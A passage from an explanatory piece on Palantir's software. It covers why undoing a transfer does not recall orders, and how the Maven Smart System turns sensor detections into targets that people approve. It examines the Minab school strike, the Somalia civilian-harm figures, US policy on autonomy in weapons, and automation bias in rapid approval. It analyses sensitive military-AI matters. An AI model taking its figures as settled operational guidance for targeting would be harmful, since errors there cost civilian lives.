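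Undoing an action also doesn't recall anything the software has sent to other systems. Suppose "Request transfer" has sent the order to the warehouse, and the officer presses undo five seconds later. The transfer object disappears from the Ontology, but the warehouse still has the order. Because of the undo, the records still show 200 batteries in Alder after a truck has left with them, and the next assistant offers them to somebody else.

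A separate "Cancel transfer" action is safer. It would send the warehouse a cancellation and keep the transfer visible, with the status "cancellation requested", until the warehouse confirms. The builder can also delay orders, for instance by releasing approved transfers once an hour, so that a mistake noticed before the next release has no effect outside the Ontology. After the convoy has left, correcting the record only helps people who read it later. Someone still has to reach the driver, and if the batteries have already gone into another unit's radios, the brigade needs a new delivery.

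## Language models and human approval in the Maven Smart System

A missile strike cannot be undone, so safeguards in targeting have to work before anyone fires. In March 2026, when US forces had been using the Maven Smart System in strikes on Iran, the Hungarian news site Infostart reported Palantir's assurance that its software makes no lethal decisions independently and that people always control the choice and approval of targets. Whether people have that control in practice depends on how armed forces use the software, and they keep most of the evidence secret.

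### How a detection becomes a target

Maven combines two kinds of software with separate histories, which Shabibi (2026) traces in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars. The first is image recognition, also called computer vision. Several defence contractors, at first under the Pentagon's lead, trained algorithms to detect objects such as vehicles in drone video and other aerial and satellite images. The second is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for showing those detections alongside other data and acting on them. Google was Maven's first technology partner, but it left in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir stepped in.

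Press accounts describe roughly this sequence:

1. Drones, satellites, radar and intelligence reports supply data.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that might be targets.
3. The Maven Smart System combines these marks with other intelligence in one display.
4. Analysts decide which candidates to pursue, and someone with the authority approves an attack.
5. The software passes the decision to the systems that carry it out.

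These accounts are much less detailed than Palantir's commercial documentation, and they don't describe the conditions for nominating a target or what the approver sees. If Maven follows the same pattern as AIP, a candidate target is an object with links to its source images, and a predefined action moves it to the next stage. That action could include a check that rejects any target too close to a school. But if a building became a school last year and nobody updated its record, the check would still pass because it relies on the record, as with Birch's old count.

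In October 2019, a detection by Maven led to an attack during a US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, describes the attack, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which revealed the software's role this year. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

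A person decided to attack that vehicle, so the raid meets the standard in Palantir's assurance. But the software had flagged the vehicle, and the commander might never have considered it otherwise. "People choose the targets" can mean that people search for targets themselves, or that they approve or reject what the software has found.

### Image recognition and language models

An image detector draws a box around part of an image and gives it a label such as "truck", usually with a score. Testers can compare its boxes with images that people have labelled, and count the misses and false alarms. If the detector is looking for something rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them missile launchers, and the detector finds 90% of the launchers but also mislabels 1% of the other vehicles. It marks 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles,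 so the share of correct marks is

$$\frac{45}{45 + 99.5} \approx 31\%.$$

Analysts would have to reject two marks out of three.

The few published accuracy figures are old. Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or below 30% in snow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which cites The Intercept, her book puts the detection accuracy of the first generation of models below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Developers have had years to improve on these results, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the current models are.

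Language models came to Maven later, and their tasks there are less clear. In June 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that Maven takes language models and "makes them actually lethal and useful in the battlefield", as Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War* reported, but he didn't name the tasks. Palantir's April 2023 video demonstrating AIP is more specific, although it shows an invented scenario, not Maven in service. In it, an operator types requests to a chatbot, and a commander receives the resulting options for an attack.

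| Request in the video | What the model has to do | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| How many anti-tank missiles does a team have? | Look up a record | An old count, or the wrong property |
| Which enemy unit is probably in the area? | Draw an inference from the equipment that sensors have detected | A plausible guess that the data don't support |
| Send a drone for better images | Fill in an action | The wrong place, within the operator's permissions |
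| Suggest three ways to attack | Plan | Leaving out a better option, or a hospital near the route |

The Ontology helps most with the first request, which resembles the question about radio batteries. It helps less with the second and fourth, whose answers aren't stored anywhere. A commander who picks one of three plans has approved it, but the model has already left out every other plan.

Models may also read intelligence reports and extract details such as coordinates. If a model copies a latitude of 34.52 as 34.25, the point moves about 30 kilometres. Both are valid latitudes, so only a check against another source would reveal the mistake. With image recognition, an analyst can look at the part of the image the model has marked.

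Customers can also change the model behind these tasks. Sankar said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Users could choose among several models, according to the German investor site finanzen.net (*Palantir-Aktie bleibt volatil*). This protects an army if it loses a supplier, but the new model may make different mistakes or make them at a different rate, so tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

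### Maven's status in 2026

Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the May 2024 contract was meant to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. Less than two years later, Maven had more than 100,000 users by the Pentagon's count.

In a letter dated 9 March 2026, Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record. *Gray State*, in the newsletter thewinepress, reprints part of the Reuters report that disclosed the letter. Feinberg wrote that the new status would give Maven stable, long-term funding and speed up its adoption across the armed forces. He also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and gave the Army responsibility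 for future contracts with Palantir.

The same month, Cameron Stanley, who heads that office, demonstrated Maven at Palantir's conference. Government offices often promote the systems they oversee, but this makes outside evaluation more valuable, because the people responsible for finding Maven's faults also have to persuade the rest of the military to use it.

The order was due to take effect by the end of September. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept in mid-November was still citing Feinberg's letter to describe the change, so it isn't clear from that coverage whether every part of the move was complete. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland, which already had an agreement with Palantir, had signed a contract for Maven.

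### The Iran strikes and the school in Minab

By the time Reuters reported Feinberg's letter, US forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks, and Maven was already the military's main AI system. Even 2,000 strikes in 21 days would average one every 15 minutes. That rate gives an idea of how much work the approvers had, but not of how long anyone spent on a target, because planners can prepare targets far in advance and many teams work in parallel.

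In February, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 123 schoolchildren, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. News reports, including one by Bloomberg, suggested that military personnel had relied too heavily on Maven. In an interview with CBS's *Face the Nation*, which aired in part on 11 October 2026, Sankar said, "The Bloomberg reporting is wrong," and "the likely cause is human error" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He added that people should wait for the final investigation.

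| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| A strike hit the school and killed at least 123 children | Reported as fact; Sankar didn't dispute it |
| US forces used Maven in the Iran campaign | Reported by Reuters; Karp has praised Maven's role |
| Personnel relied too heavily on Maven in the Minab strike | Alleged in news reports; Sankar denies it |
| Human error was the likely cause | Sankar's view, ahead of the final investigation |
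| A language model caused or contributed to the error | Not alleged in Sankar's quoted remarks or in the coverage of them |

The allegation and the denial don't fully contradict each other. Someone who approves a target because the software displays it, without checking further, makes a human error by relying too heavily on the software. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even trained people do this. Sankar's explanation would clear Maven only if the software had no influence on the mistake, for example if an analyst typed in a wrong location that nothing in Maven had suggested.

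An investigator could distinguish these possibilities using fairly ordinary records of where the target's location came from, how old the building information was, what the approver's screen showed and how long it was open. The logs would also show whether a language model had summarised a report or ranked the target. Such logs may not exist, since the Army's 2025 memo found that another battlefield system had none.

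Sankar also said, as Asianet Newsable reported, that Palantir had responded by building more AI tools to check work "outside the process that we own". The wording implies that he places the mistake outside Palantir's part of the process. An extra check is worth having if it uses different information. Suppose it catches 80% of ordinary mistakes, but half of all mistakes come from a wrong record that the check also reads. It would catch none of those, so 60% of all mistakes would remain:

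$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6.$$

Checking a recent image of the building would help in such cases, but having a second model read the same entry would not. In his quoted remarks, Sankar doesn't specify what the new agents compare.

### What the Somalia study can show

The only figures on civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in a conflict come from Somalia. Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the third row is derived from the first two.

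| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from the higher rate. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. If the shares correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed.

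The Intercept names other changes that could explain the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi couldn't compare strikes with and without Maven. Iraq and Syria wouldn't be a good comparison either, because Maven arrived there in the same month.

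The Intercept claims that no evidence supports advocates who say AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but it doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths. The figures are consistent with its claim but can't rule out a benefit, because the counts could look the same if Maven had made each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules made each one much more dangerous.

The study has even less bearing on Palantir's design for language models. Maven was first used in Somalia for image recognition, before Google left and Palantir stepped in. Palantir may have been involved for part of the two years that followed, but that period ended more than three years before the company launched AIP. The study therefore can't show whether the Ontology, predefined actions or staged approval make language models safe.

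Making targets easier to find can increase total harm even if each strike does less. Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike, so if better software halves the harm per strike and the military strikes three times as often, the total rises by half. The Intercept notes that more strikes are consistent with Maven's purpose, which includes finding more targets and speeding up the process.

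### Palantir's case for civilian protection

In November 2026, Palantir presented its software as a way to protect civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this focus to the company's challenge in a divided Washington. Asked about the Somalia study, a spokesperson said that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In his shareholder letter that month, Karp called Palantir's employees "the pioneers of a genuine and viable antiwar movement", and he told investors that the company's products are "built to avoid war", as Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* reported.

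These are two separate arguments. The first is that an enemy who expects to lose won't start a war. That may be true, but it concerns military strength in general and would apply equally to a better tank. The second is that Maven makes the strikes that do happen more precise. One could test this by comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, for similar targets and under the same rules of engagement. The statements quoted in these reports include no such figures, and only the military could produce them.

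Karp also argued in a February 2026 letter that detailed permissions and working audit logs let a state's agents see only what they should. In targeting, these controls would help mainly after a strike, by showing who approved what, but they wouldn't reveal that a building marked as a barracks is a school.

### What US policy requires

The main US rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 version), requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and has no list of facts that an approver must see.

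The directive also doesn't require a person to approve every target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department may develop and field such weapons, usually after senior officials have reviewed them. Maven proposes targets and doesn't fire on them, so this review probably doesn't apply to it. Palantir's assurance that people approve every target is therefore stricter than the directive, and it is true only while the customer chooses to work that way.

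The law of war applies whatever software an army uses. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian and to presume, when in doubt, that a school isn't being used for military purposes. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since July 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has also directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A wrong database entry that shows no uncertainty can therefore remove the doubt that would have triggered the presumption.

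In 2023, the United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI. States that endorse it should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias.

In November 2026, states were deciding at a UN conference whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Intercept notes that the treaty would not cover target-identification systems such as Maven, because the UN definition of an autonomous weapon requires one system to both select and strike a target.

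### Whether approval at this speed is real judgment

Military users mostly describe the speed as a benefit. Sankar told CBS that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that with Maven, about 20 people at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

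A targeting officer told Manson for her 2024 article that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Other people still have to approve an attack after this sign-off. But if each of them assumes that the previous officer looked closely, the target may get only one 45-second check despite having several approvals.

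*The 'Need' for Speed* (Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, 2024) argues that the pace and scale of AI-supported targeting put pressure on the human judgment that the law depends on, and that rules on autonomous weapons don't address this problem. Infostart also reports that UN expert bodies have warned that autonomous target selection raises ethical, legal and security problems, especially if the AI works from biased data. The concern about biased data applies even if, as Palantir can argue, Maven doesn't select targets autonomously, because the human approver sees the same data.

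Sankar argued that AI helps personnel carry out safety checks and verify targets more consistently. This is a good argument because a tired analyst may forget to look up a list of protected sites, while ordinary software will do so every time. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Manson in 2024 that a person checks the result of every step that involves AI. She also acknowledged that software recommending attack plans and weapons often did worse than people in exercises at the time.

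Fast decisions are not always worse, because some targets move. The crew of the Vincennes would have done better if they had trusted their computer. Much of the 4,000 hours was probably spent collecting files from separate systems rather than on moral deliberation.

The reduction in staff may still remove a safeguard that no one designed. Suppose each of 50 people who handled a target file had just a 5% chance of recognising that the building was a school. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one of them would notice is

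$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

One person replacing the 50 people would need to be right 92% of the time to do as well. The real figure was lower, because the 50 shared sources and didn't all look at the same things. Even so, a customer shouldn't assume the software has taken over the checking along with the paperwork.

How the staff use the time they save probably matters most. If they prepare the same number of targets faster, they can spend the extra hours looking for recent images and calling people who know the area, but if they produce more targets instead, each approver has more to review. That choice belongs to commanders, and neither the directive nor Palantir's assurance settles it. Commanders could learn a good deal from an exercise in which someone plants a school among the candidate targets, gives the staff a realistic workload, and counts how many approvers reject it.
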